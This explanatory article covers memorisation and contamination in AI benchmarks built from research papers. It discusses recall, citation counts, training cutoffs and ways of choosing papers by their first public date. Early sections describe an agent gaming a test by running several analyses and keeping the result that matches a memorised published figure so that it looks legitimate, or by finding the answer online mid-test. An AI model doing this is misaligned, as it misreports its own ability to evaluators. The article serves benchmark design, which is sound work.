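# Memorisation and contamination in benchmarks built from recent research papers

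## How an answer in a paper can reach the model being tested

A benchmark is a set of tasks with known answers and a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Many newer benchmarks test *agents*, which are language models that work in several steps with tools such as a code interpreter or web search. Realistic tasks with checked answers take a lot of work to write, and research papers contain plenty of them, so benchmark builders often take a task and its answer from a published paper. But language models are trained on very large collections of text that include research papers, so an agent may get a task right because its model has memorised the answer from the paper.

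Suppose economists find that a subsidy for cold storage in fishing villages raised weekly household income by 11.3%. They publish the result in a paper and put their survey data in a public archive. A benchmark builder picks this as a *target paper*, the published paper that supplies a task and its correct answer. The builder reruns the analysis to check that the archived data give 11.3%, then writes an instruction ("estimate the effect of the subsidy on weekly household income, in percent"). The builder attaches the data without the paper and counts any answer from 11.2 to 11.4 as correct. The instruction, the data and the scoring rule together make one *item*.

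A correct answer shows skill in data analysis only if it came from the data. An agent could type the published figure, 11.3, without opening the file and get full marks. Anyone analysing the survey also has to decide whether to drop extreme incomes and how to adjust for the season, and the defensible choices might give 8.9, 11.3 and 12.6. An agent whose model has partly memorised the published figure can run all three versions and keep the one that matches. This is harder to spot because the code will look like a legitimate analysis.

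### Exposure, recall, recognition and contamination

*Exposure* means that the model's training data contains the paper or other text that reports its findings. *Recall* means producing the paper's content from what the model learned in training, word for word or in substance. *Recognition* means identifying which paper an item comes from. *Contamination* means that the model gets a benchmark's answers in any way other than by doing the task. Each of the first three can occur without the one that follows it.

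A model may have had the fishing paper in its training data and still be unable to produce the figure when asked. This exposure without recall is common even in strong models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the original text leading up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but such models could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning before they answered. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but did not know without it. Agents reason at length, and the wording of an item often resembles the paper's, so a model that fails a quick question about the fishing study may still produce 11.3 during the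 task.

A model can recall a result without recognising its source, for example by producing 11.3% at the mention of cold storage and fishing income while being unable to name the study. Recognition can also occur without contamination, as when the model names the paper and its authors from the column headings in the data but cannot recall the figure. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found similarly patchy memory in *Hubble*, where they trained models on data into which they had inserted known texts, including invented biographies. A model could memorise one fact from a document and miss another. An agent that can look the paper up during the test can be contaminated without any earlier exposure to it.

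Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, found no unified definition of contamination in the field. Under some definitions they describe, an overlap between training and test data doesn't count as contamination unless it raises the score. It is clearer to separate whether an answer reached the model from whether it affected the score, because an agent can have been exposed to the answer and still do the analysis and report its result.

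### Knowing the paper and knowing the field

A model trained on a thousand development-economics papers will have learned that households in one village resemble each other, that incomes need adjusting for season, and that subsidies like this one tend to have modest positive effects. Human economists know these things too, and a benchmark of research skill may reasonably reward that knowledge. Knowing the figure 11.3 is different because it doesn't help with any other dataset. To distinguish the two kinds of knowledge, a benchmark builder can ask whether the knowledge would still help with a survey from another country that had a different true answer.

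The line is less clear in practice. If the item asked only whether the subsidy raised or lowered income, general knowledge would be enough to get most of the marks, and the item would be a bad one even without contamination. A correct, exact output also doesn't prove that a model has read the exact text. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a model with about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) completed 74.4% of the sequences in one experiment word for word, though none had appeared in that form in its training data.

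### The routes

The model may have been trained on the paper itself. Most developers do not list their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does. Its report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a main training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 805 billion, or 13.6%, come from 83.8 million academic PDFs. The mix also includes a separate collection of arXiv papers in their original LaTeX, repeated to bring it from 21.4 to 50.8 billion tokens. Many papers are still missing. The crawler did not bypass paywalls, filters removed documents that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers, and the final mix holds about a third as many PDFs as the crawl collected.

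The same report shows that a *training cutoff*, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing, can differ between sources of data. The PDFs and web pages run to December 2024, the LaTeX papers stop in April 2023, and Wikipedia stops in March 2023. A paper from early 2024 could be in the training data as a PDF but not as LaTeX.

**Later papers and posts.** Related-work sections, blogs and policy briefs often repeat a paper's result, for example that a cold-storage subsidy raised fishing incomes by 11.3%. The paper's citation count is a rough sign of how much such text exists. A model can learn the result even if these texts reword it. When Wei and colleagues trained models on varied paraphrases of biographies instead of exact copies, the models could still supply the personal details. At high repetition, the larger model did better when given only a name than its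 counterpart trained on identical copies. Paraphrased exam questions did not show the same effect, so the finding may apply better to plain facts about a named thing, such as a paper's headline result.

The economists may have put their code on GitHub, with a notebook that still displays its results or a README that quotes them. Code from GitHub makes up 6.89% of the *Olmo 3* training mix. Even a script without results shows which of the defensible analyses the economists chose.

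Once the builder releases a benchmark, its questions and answers appear together on the web, where the next crawl can collect them. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a tool for searching very large text collections, found non-trivial contamination in 12 of 24 widely used benchmarks across three major corpora.

**Web search during the test.** An agent with a browser can find the paper, or the benchmark, while it works.

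Keeping the benchmark secret does not block any of the first three routes. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination in this way, by the defence it gets past.

| Type | What leaks | In the fishing example | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item itself | The benchmark's question and answer are in the training data | Keeping items private; removing them from training data |
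| Derivative | The source the item came from | The economists' paper is in the training data | Control over sources; items that combine several sources |
| Temporal | The outcome of something the item treats as open | The item asks for a forecast of the trial, and the model has read the result | Questions still unresolved at the cutoff |
| Distributional | The pattern of the item | The item is new, but a stock script for subsidy studies solves it | Altered versions that test the same skill |
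| Acquired | The answer, during the run | The agent finds the paper online | Isolation from the network; review of the agent's record |

A benchmark made from published papers is the standard case of derivative contamination. Angulo and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that such a benchmark "is contaminated upon creation". By their own account, prior access becomes contamination only when it lets a system reach the score by some means other than the claimed ability, and a paper that no model can recall doesn't provide one. They are right that hardly anyone reports on the problem. Two outside coders reviewed system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports for them, and of the 38 documents in the final count, 11% mentioned derivative contamination and none covered it fully.

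### What exposure does to scores

Comparing a model's scores on papers it has and has not seen would be weak evidence of the effect of exposure, because the two sets differ in other ways, such as difficulty and fame. A few groups have therefore controlled the exposure themselves.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch at five sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters. The training text included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's test set, which has 5,000 competition mathematics problems. They trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies. Up to about 10 copies, the models solved hardly more problems than models with no exposure. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the ceiling. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers,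 scores fell back to practically zero at every level of exposure they tested, because the models had memorised the text without learning the mathematics.

Schaeffer and colleagues also measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts the text of the correct solutions, and found that even a single copy lowered it. They fitted a curve to estimate the lowest loss that clean training could reach with unlimited computing power, and almost every model that had seen at least one copy was already below it. That estimate extrapolates a long way from five small models. But lower loss with unchanged scores means that exposure had affected the models without letting them recall the solutions well enough to use them.

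The MATH solutions in this experiment can run to nearly 2,000 tokens, and a model reciting one from memory can go wrong at any of them; scores fell as solutions got longer. The answer 11.3 is only a few tokens long. When a test requires only a short answer or a choice between options, far fewer than 10 copies can raise scores. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted questions from seven such benchmarks into the training data of models of up to 1.6 billion parameters, each question 4 to 144 times, and held back 10,000 questions for comparison. The largest model scored 52% on the held-back questions, 68% on those it had seen four times and 95% on those it had seen 144 times. For the smallest model, with 124 million parameters, four copies raised the score by only 6 points.

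Those models had about 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla after the model that made it popular. Developers now routinely train for far longer, and Bordt and colleagues found that the effect of contamination fades with longer training. They gave a 124-million-parameter model all its contaminated questions early on and then continued training on fresh text. After five times the Chinchilla amount of fresh text, even questions the model had seen 144 times brought no advantage. In a second test, they showed a partly trained seven-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B, four benchmarks four times each, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain. *Train Once, Answer All* reports the same near-complete forgetting of light contamination in its one-billion-parameter model.

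Forgetting depends on when and how the repeats arrive. Bordt and colleagues saw the strongest effect for questions spread evenly through training, which is roughly how a much-repeated finding would appear in shuffled web text. Wei and colleagues found that texts inserted only in the first quarter of training were forgotten by the end, while those from the last quarter were retained unusually well.

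The third experiment measures how exposure affects a model that is already trained. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 small database and programming tasks, each with one missing value and four options to fill it. The right option depends on a private link between a code name and a value. The task doesn't reveal this link, so a model without it can only guess. Singh then trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights added to an existing model), each on the links for a different half of the tasks, and compared the results on every task between the adapter trained on its link and the one that wasn't. Because both adapters are tested on the same tasks, a difference can't be explained by the exposed tasks being easier.

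In Singh's test, which covered 589,824 answers from Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points above a chance level of 25%. The gain was almost the same when the tasks were reworded (3.2 to 10.3 points), and 2.8 to 5.6 points remained when the tables and fields were renamed. The gains that Schaeffer and colleagues found disappeared with rewording, but the two tests require different things of a model. Singh's paraphrases keep the code name and the answer, so a model only needs to have learned one short association. An item built from a paper is closer to Singh's tasks, because its setting and answer (for example, a cold-storage subsidy in fishing villages and 11.3) stay the same however the builder phrases it.

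Singh's effect of 3 to 11 points is a very poor estimate of how much ordinary web text changes a benchmark score, and Singh does not offer it as one. Each record appeared 32 times in training that came after the model's main training, and the strength of the adapters was a setting of the experiment.

### From small models to large ones

*The Contamination Paradox* attributes the difference between strong effects in some experiments and negligible ones in others to the benchmark's share of the training text and the size of the model. As scale increases, these two factors push the effect in opposite directions. For the largest model of Schaeffer and colleagues, 100 copies of the MATH test set made up about 2% of the training text. A paper of 10,000 tokens that appears once in the *Olmo 3* mix makes up less than two billionths of it. Based on share alone, a single paper should have a negligible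 effect.

Larger models need fewer repeats to memorise a text. Wei and colleagues compared models with one and eight billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with inserted texts repeated up to 256 times. Memorisation increased with the number of parameters but decreased with the amount of training text. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy of a test question was enough to raise accuracy on three benchmarks. After 16 copies of a biography, the eight-billion-parameter model in this group could pick out a missing detail almost perfectly if the prompt supplied the rest of the biography, but did much less well from the name alone. A benchmark item similarly supplies much of the context from the paper, including the setting, the variables and often the method.

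None of these experiments used a model as large as a current frontier model, and Schaeffer, Bordt and Singh inserted test items or the private facts behind them, not source papers. Bordt and colleagues estimate from Llama 3 405B's training settings that it has forgotten the first tenth of its training data, but they did not test the model. They also warn that models may forget unique, identifiable information differently from benchmark questions, and a specific figure from a study is arguably that kind of information. So a builder cannot derive a safe number of copies from this work, and has to find out what the model being tested remembers of the source papers.

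## Why findings in rarely cited papers are harder to recall

A model is more likely to recall something that appears more often in its training data, and every work that cites a paper repeats part of it. A work that cites the fishing paper lists the paper's title, authors, journal and year in its references. The sentence containing the citation often gives the main claim, for example that cold storage raised incomes in fishing villages, and occasionally the figure of 11.3%. A model trained on the citing works is therefore exposed to parts of the paper many times, even if the paper itself appears in the training data once or never. Nobody outside the developer can count these repetitions in a closed model's training data, but benchmark builders can use the paper's citation count, which is easy to look up, as a proxy.

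### From citations to training text

*Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) checked whether highly cited papers appear more often in training data by searching two open collections. These were the OLMo 2 training data (6.1 trillion tokens) and RedPajama (1.4 trillion), a public reproduction of the data Meta used for LLaMA. The researchers counted how often the title and first author's name appeared together for each of 6,048 papers from all levels of citation. The average count was close to zero for papers with up to four citations, then rose unevenly and was consistently higher above 128 citations. The search needed an almost exact match, so it could miss a mention with different capitals or punctuation, and a count of zero doesn't show that a paper is missing from the data.

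They also counted Google results for each paper's title and authors. A few short titles inflate the averages (one uncited paper, "Is this tragic or comic", returned 49.3 million results), but the medians are informative. The median was 2 results for papers with 0–2 citations, 3 for those with 65–128, 10 for those with 1,025–2,048, and 182 for those with more than 4,096. The searches used the full title and every author, so they would miss a blog post that mentions only the paper's finding. Even so, citation count seems to separate famous papers from the rest much better than it separates a paper with 3 citations from one with 60.

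### From repetition to recall

Studies from 2019 onwards had found signs that models memorise text more readily when it is repeated. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) then measured the effect across a whole training set. They tested the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on passages from the Pile, the 825-gigabyte text collection used to train them. They gave a model the opening of a passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model continued it with exactly the right 50 tokens. The passages occurred between 2 and about 900 times in the data. The share that a model could complete rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling raised the share by about the same amount. Models rarely completed passages with only a few copies, but it did happen.

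A model ten times larger also completed 19 percentage points more of the passages. To test whether larger models were just better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Longer openings also raised the completion rate, from 33% after 50 tokens of context to 65% after 450 for the largest model.

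*Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports the same straight-line relationship for both number of copies and model size. It also reports that, among passages with few copies, models memorise structurally complex ones less than simple ones. A short, plain claim may therefore need less repetition than a dense methods paragraph.

These experiments counted exact copies, whereas citing works that report a finding reword it. The *Hubble* experiments with paraphrased biographies suggest that models can still recall a plain fact when it is reworded, but a citation helps recall less than a copy does, because many citing works never mention the result.

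### How recall rises with citations

In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) compared papers' citation counts with how accurately GPT-4.1 recalled them. Niimi asked the model for five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics and checked all 100 references by hand against Google Scholar. Only 15 were completely correct, 68 pointed to a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. For 81 of the references to real papers, Niimi used a language model to score how similar the generated reference was to the true one. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75.

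Niimi then rescaled the scores so that the worst reference in the sample got 0 and the best got 1, and fitted an S-shaped curve with an intercept of −2.360 and a slope of 0.523. For a paper with c citations, it gives:

rescaled similarity = 1 / (1 + e^(2.360 − 0.523 × ln c))

The similarity is about 0.24 at 10 citations (where ln c is 2.30 and the exponent is 1.16), 0.51 at 100 and 0.78 at 1,000. It reaches 0.5 at about 91 citations, where 0.523 × ln c equals 2.360.

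The value of 0.24 is a similarity score, not a probability of recall. When GPT-4.1 named a paper with 10 citations, the reference was typically about a quarter of the way from the worst in the sample to the best. The calculation excludes the papers that GPT-4.1 never named and the 17 inventions. A reference can also score high despite serious errors. One with invented co-authors and the wrong journal, volume and pages had a similarity of 0.80 before rescaling.

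Niimi also concludes that GPT-4.1 reproduces references almost word for word above about 1,000 citations. Niimi read that number off the plot, where the scores bunch up near the top, but the fitted curve is well short of 1 at that point. A successor paper, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2026), gives the two thresholds as about 90 and about 1,200 citations. The second comes from the least-cited paper in the near-perfect group, which has 1,248 citations. Near-perfect references begin to appear around that point, but they are not guaranteed above it. The same paper lists faulty references to works with 2,613, 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations, and only 15 of the 100 references were completely correct, although half were to works with more than 818 citations.

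The successor reanalyses the same 100 references, so it does not independently confirm the first result. It adds that, as citations increase, GPT-4.1 gets some parts of a reference right before others, starting with titles and first authors. Co-authors and journal names in the faulty references were nearly always wrong below about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers stayed unreliable even for famous papers. The publication year had no relationship with citation count (r = 0.04). Niimi's explanation is that people mention titles and first authors in running text, while the other details appear mostly in reference lists. The model seems to guess the year from when the topic was active.

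Something similar probably applies to findings. A citing work is more likely to repeat that the subsidy raised incomes than that it raised them by 11.3%, and more likely to repeat 11.3% than a coefficient from the paper's appendix. When a model doesn't remember a figure, it can give a typical value for the field instead, or merge two sources. GPT-4.1 paired the author list of a famous paper on generative adversarial networks with a title that sounds like a survey of the subject, and it might mix up two subsidy trials in the same way.

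### Larger models recall less-cited papers

Niimi tested a single model. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from "health" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas". An automated service checked the 8,913 references the models produced. Each reference's score was a rating of how well its details matched a real paper, multiplied by a rating of its relevance to the topic. Smith co-founded the checking service, so the other four authors validated it. The service agreed with human reviewers on 94.4% of ratings, and in every disagreement it had failed to confirm a real paper.

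For 16 models of known size, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, Smith and colleagues fitted this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a large index of research. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The formula gives these values:

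| Model size | Topic with 1,000 works | Topic with 1,000,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.81 |

The largest model should do better on the small topic than the smallest model does on the large one. Going by the two coefficients, a tenfold increase in model size makes up for a topic having about 1,600 times fewer works.

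Smith and colleagues motivate the formula with a theory of how networks store facts. A model has to store many more facts than it has dimensions, so the facts overlap and each one interferes slightly with the recall of the others. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and extra parameters reduce the interference. A model recalls a fact when the fact's signal is stronger than the interference, so a larger model can recall facts it has seen less often. The data are consistent with this theory but don't rule out others.

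The formula explains 60% of the variation in scores. Training also matters, since Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32 while Qwen3 8B, a model of the same size, averaged 0.05. Topic size is an imperfect measure of how often a paper is repeated in the training data. A model asked for ten references on health has far more famous papers to choose from than one asked about rural school dropout, so it could score higher even if each paper appeared equally often in its training data.

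Smith and colleagues also looked up how often other works had cited the references that the models recalled correctly. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B, 806 for the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 589 for a fine-tuned version. Across ten models, the median fell by slightly more than half with each tenfold increase in model size. The researchers could not match about a tenth of the references to an OpenAlex record, and those were disproportionately obscure, so the true medians are probably lower.

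A citation limit that is safe for one model may therefore fail for a larger one. Suppose a builder finds that an 8-billion-parameter model recalls nothing from papers with fewer than 200 citations. If the limit moves at the same rate as the median, a model 50 times larger would need a limit of about 50. No one has tested whether the limit moves at that rate, and a median is weak evidence about the least-cited papers a model can recall. The calculation isn't possible for the leading closed models, because their developers do not publish parameter counts.

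### Papers the models did not choose

Niimi and Smith both left the choice of papers to the models, which name famous ones. The references in Niimi's sample had a median of 818 citations. The median was 7 in the 1.92 million papers that Zhong and colleagues assembled from a random sample of a large index. About 37% of those papers had at most two citations, and fewer than 0.5% had more than 512. A benchmark builder looking for rarely cited papers is choosing from a range that Niimi and Smith hardly observed.

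Zhong and colleagues sampled 9,108 papers from eight fields, with up to 100 from each field in each of 13 citation bands. They gave three models each paper's title and year, asked for its authors, and measured error as the share of names that were either missing or invented. For papers with 0–2 citations, the error was above 98% for all three models. For the most-cited papers, it fell to 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. After adjustment for field, year, title length and number of authors, each doubling of citations reduced the odds of an error by about a third. The prompt did not let the models decline to answer, which may inflate the number of invented names but doesn't explain why that number falls as citations rise.

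Zhong and colleagues also found information about citation counts inside two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Using the models' internal activations just before they began to answer, the researchers could predict 59–62% of the variation in log citation counts, compared with 13% using only the wording of the titles. When they suppressed this signal, the model made more mistakes on papers whose authors it otherwise got right. The model's internal representation of how well known a paper is therefore seems to affect recall, though the experiment covers only authorship.

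A multiple-choice version of the test produced the most awkward result for benchmark builders. Zhong and colleagues showed GPT-4o each paper's true author list alongside three other teams of the same size from the same field. Even for papers with 0–2 citations, its accuracy was 79% after correction for guessing. They conclude that the model usually stores the information but fails to retrieve it.

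That conclusion may be too strong, since GPT-4o could choose authors whose other work fits the title without remembering the paper. Zhong and colleagues tried two harder versions of the test. In the first, each wrong list differed from the true one by a single author, and accuracy stayed the same. But if each wrong list replaced a different author, GPT-4o could have found the true list by picking the one that overlapped most with the others. The second version, which replaced an author with a real collaborator of the first author, is a better control. Accuracy dropped in that version but remained far above chance.

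Even a partial effect of this kind matters for agents. An agent that has run several defensible analyses of the fishing data must choose among the results, as in a multiple-choice question. Of these, 11.3 might be the most familiar to its model, even if the model could not produce that number unprompted. A low citation count protects better against an agent entering a remembered answer than against an agent using a faint memory to choose between analyses.

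### From titles and authors to findings

All of these studies measure recall of bibliographic details, whereas benchmark items test recall of findings. A model could recall either without the other. Every citing work repeats the title but only some repeat the result, which should make the result harder to recall. But a model could also learn the result from a news story that doesn't name the paper.

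Models recall more than titles. In *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of optimisation problems from published papers, Claude Fable 5 gave accurate, paper-specific details of the method for 57.2% of the papers when given only their titles. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) tested recall of findings. An agent received a study's reference and main claim, but not its data, and had to state the published effect size. The test flagged a study if the answer was within 0.05 of the published value in Cohen's d, a standard unit for effect sizes. A good guess can also fall within that range, especially in a field where most effects are small.

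*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) defines a fact as incompressible if a model cannot work it out from other facts and has to store it. The figure of 11.3 is mostly incompressible, whereas a model can infer the direction of the subsidy's effect from general knowledge of the field. Repetition, and so citation count, should matter most for incompressible answers.

Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Metrics*, come closest to testing whether models remember more of the content of highly cited papers. They gave 17 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer-science papers from 2023 and 2024. Memory scores rose only slightly with citation count, with an overall rank correlation of 0.15. Llama-3.2-3B, which showed the strongest relationship between the two, scored 32% on papers with no citations and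 42% on papers with 500 or more. Scores followed citation count most closely on questions about authors and least closely on questions about methods. Shen and colleagues suggest that models pick up methods from tutorials, code and later papers, so a right answer needn't come from memory of the original. If findings follow the same pattern as methods, citation count will predict their recall less well than the authorship studies imply.

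Remembering a paper raises a model's score only if the memory contains something useful for the task. In *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026), eight models had to classify why one paper cites another. Their accuracy was almost unrelated to how often the cited work had been cited, with rank correlations of −0.02 and 0.04 on two datasets.

### Papers too new to have citations

A model can only learn from citing works that existed before its training cutoff, so the relevant measure is the *citation count at cutoff*, the number of works that had cited a paper by that date. The studies above used later counts. Niimi collected citations in October 2025 for a model with a cutoff of June 2024, and had asked for recent papers in fast-growing areas, where counts can change substantially in 16 months. A paper with 90 citations in that sample might have had 40 at the cutoff. Niimi's thresholds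 are therefore too high for citation counts at cutoff. The problem is smaller for Zhong and colleagues, whose papers all date from 2019 or earlier, but they acknowledge it too.

A low citation count at a model's training cutoff doesn't prove that the model has seen little of a paper. The 134 papers from 2024 in the *LLM-Metrics* sample were at most about six months old at most of the models' training cutoffs, and most had between zero and two citations. Yet the models' memory of these papers correlated with the citations they went on to collect by May 2026 (0.188, compared with 0.056 for the papers from 2023). Shen and colleagues infer that the models' memory reflected the attention some papers attract as soon as they appear, through preprints, blogs, project pages and news, which later brings citations, rather than the citations themselves.

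For a benchmark builder, this would mean that a new paper with no citations can be remembered relatively well if many people are already discussing it. The evidence is weak. A correlation of 0.188 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in ranks, and with 134 papers the gap between the two years could easily be chance (p is about 0.18 in a standard comparison of two correlations). The result could also arise without any memory of the papers. The wrong options in the author questions were other prominent people in the field, so a model that always picks the most famous name will do well on papers by famous authors, and those papers tend to collect more citations later. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may partly reflect how visible the authors are.

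Recent papers seem harder to recall in general. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and checked 331,809 of them. The models had invented 27.61% of the references dated 2000. This share rose steadily with the year and reached 98.75% for references dated 2025, but most of these models can have seen little or no text from that year.

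These percentages don't measure how often a model fails to recall real papers from a given year, because the model supplies the date along with the rest of the reference. If it tends to put recent dates on invented titles, the share for recent years goes up without any real paper being involved. Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1 guesses publication years makes this more plausible. The figures also don't separate the effect of age from that of fame, because older papers have had longer to collect citations. When Xu and colleagues repeated their requests, the references that came up most consistently were to well-known work such as NeRF, a method for building 3D scenes from photographs, and U-Net, a network for segmenting medical images.

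## Choosing papers by the date they became public

A model cannot have memorised a finding that first became public after the model was trained. A benchmark builder who uses only papers newer than the training data therefore doesn't have to estimate how often each paper appears in that data. The builder does need to know the model's training cutoff and the day each finding first became public, and both dates are often uncertain.

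### The procedure

The builder lists every model that the benchmark will test and looks up its stated training cutoff, taking the last day of the month if the developer gives only a month. For each candidate paper, the builder then looks for the earliest public text that reports the finding. This could be a preprint, slides from a talk, a thesis, a code repository that displays results, or the journal's online version. A paper stays in if

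F > C + g

where F is the date the finding first became public, C is the latest cutoff among the models, and g is a safety margin.

Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026), in *BioStudyBench*, list the stated cutoffs of eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 (June 2026), GPT-6 Astra (30 April 2026) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (March 2026). For a benchmark that tests these three, C is 30 June 2026. With a margin of two months, the builder keeps papers whose findings first became public after the end of August. The rule gives these decisions for four invented papers:

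| Paper | First public text with the result | Journal date | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold storage for fishing villages | Preprint, 9 February 2026 | 14 September 2026 | Reject: the preprint is older than all three cutoffs |
| School meals | Preprint, 10 July 2026 | None yet | Reject: later than every cutoff, but within the margin |
| Bus fares | Preprint, 8 September 2026 | 20 November 2026 | Keep |
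| Seed vouchers | Preprint, 22 September 2026 | None yet | Keep, but check the protocol registered in 2024 |

A builder who checked only journal dates would accept the fishing paper, although its result had been public since February. The school-meals paper could be used in a benchmark that tests only GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, because C would then be 30 April.

The seed-voucher researchers registered a protocol, a plan they filed before they had results. It can't contain the results, but it may show which of several defensible analyses they chose. If the item tests that choice, the builder should use the protocol's date instead.

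Telling a model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date does not make an older paper safe to use in a benchmark. Li and colleagues cite studies in which models given such instructions still used later knowledge and recalled memorised values.

### What a stated cutoff covers

Developers publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's answers may be out of date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a cutoff doesn't guarantee the model has seen nothing newer. The model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date, which is one reason for leaving a margin after the cutoff.

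Some models have two official dates. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page distinguishes the training data cutoff from the "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Fable 5.1, both are June 2026. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the page gives a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025, but the training data run to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* A benchmark builder who used the February date would include five months of papers that the model may have seen.

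A stated cutoff may also cover only part of the training. Developers first pre-train a model on a large collection of text, then refine it in post-training with smaller and more selective data. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, Nemotron 3 Ultra's pre-training data end in September 2025 and its post-training data end in May 2026. Grok 4.6's supplemental training used data from as late as June 2026.

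*Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) raises this problem about its own result. The physics olympiad took place in July 2025, six months after the stated cutoff of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but before the model's release in February 2026. Developers often build several releases on the same pre-trained model, so Google could have included the exam in post-training without changing the stated cutoff.

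A stricter rule uses the model's release date instead of its cutoff. Most developers leave a model's weights unchanged after release, so the weights can't contain anything published later, though a system prompt or search tool still can. This rule would exclude about two extra months of papers for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, but almost 13 months for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The smaller amount of text in post-training may not justify a shorter margin. In the *Hubble* experiments, models retained text from the last quarter of training unusually well, so even a small amount of late text may matter.

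For some models, it isn't clear whether the developer has stated a cutoff. *Beyond Passing Tests* found none for DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot in the sources it examined, but Li and colleagues list developer-published dates for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (December 2025), Z.ai's GLM 5.3 (January 2026) and Qwen3.8 27B (September 2025). The two papers may have used different documents, so a benchmark builder should save a copy of the page that supplied each date.

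Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates cutoffs from how well models answer questions about dated events. GPT-OSS-120B gave its own cutoff as September 2021, whereas the test put it at September 2023 and OpenAI had declared July 2024 (*Beyond Passing Tests* gives the declared date as June 2024). The test shows when a model's general knowledge becomes thin, but the model can still have memorised a particular paper from the months after that, so the result doesn't make papers from early 2024 safe for GPT-OSS-120B. A benchmark builder can use such a test to move a cutoff later, but not earlier.

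### Finding the first public date

A journal date can be months or years later than the first public version. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) therefore dates papers by their first arXiv posting. That works for robotics, where most papers appear on arXiv, but benchmark builders in medicine or economics have to search more widely. Li and colleagues took the earliest date from preprint servers, journals' online versions and print issues, and excluded 95 candidates because of earlier preprints. They found that databases often enter 1 January when they lack the exact date, so they treated that day as a placeholder to check.

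Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tested whether a model can work out who wrote an anonymous paper, so they needed papers that the model had not memorised. They collected about 25,000 papers dated January 2024 to October 2025 and removed those whose title or abstract closely matched an arXiv preprint from before 2024. To measure how many earlier versions this search had missed, they searched the web by title and author for a random sample of 200 of the remaining papers. They found an earlier public version of one paper (0.5%).

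The result of one paper in 200 is reassuring but imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs up to about 2.8%, or roughly three papers in a benchmark of 100. The search would also have missed a thesis or talk with a different title. Gloire and Mitra describe the versions they found as "pre-2023", so they may not have counted versions from 2023 itself, which the models could also have seen. The rate may be higher in fields where working papers circulate for years on sites other than arXiv. A benchmark usually has far fewer papers than this study, so its builder can search for each one by hand, including under earlier titles.

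The training cutoffs may cause more error in this study than the missed preprints. Gloire and Mitra treat the training data of both their models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3-70B, as ending in 2023. If the Qwen data ran into 2024, it could include many of the papers.

In the main result, Qwen2.5-72B was given a title, an abstract and five candidate authors from the same field, and it ranked the true author first 42% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. If the dates are right, a model can name a likely author of a paper it has never seen, so a correct name is only weak evidence of exposure.

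### When newer models overtake the date rule

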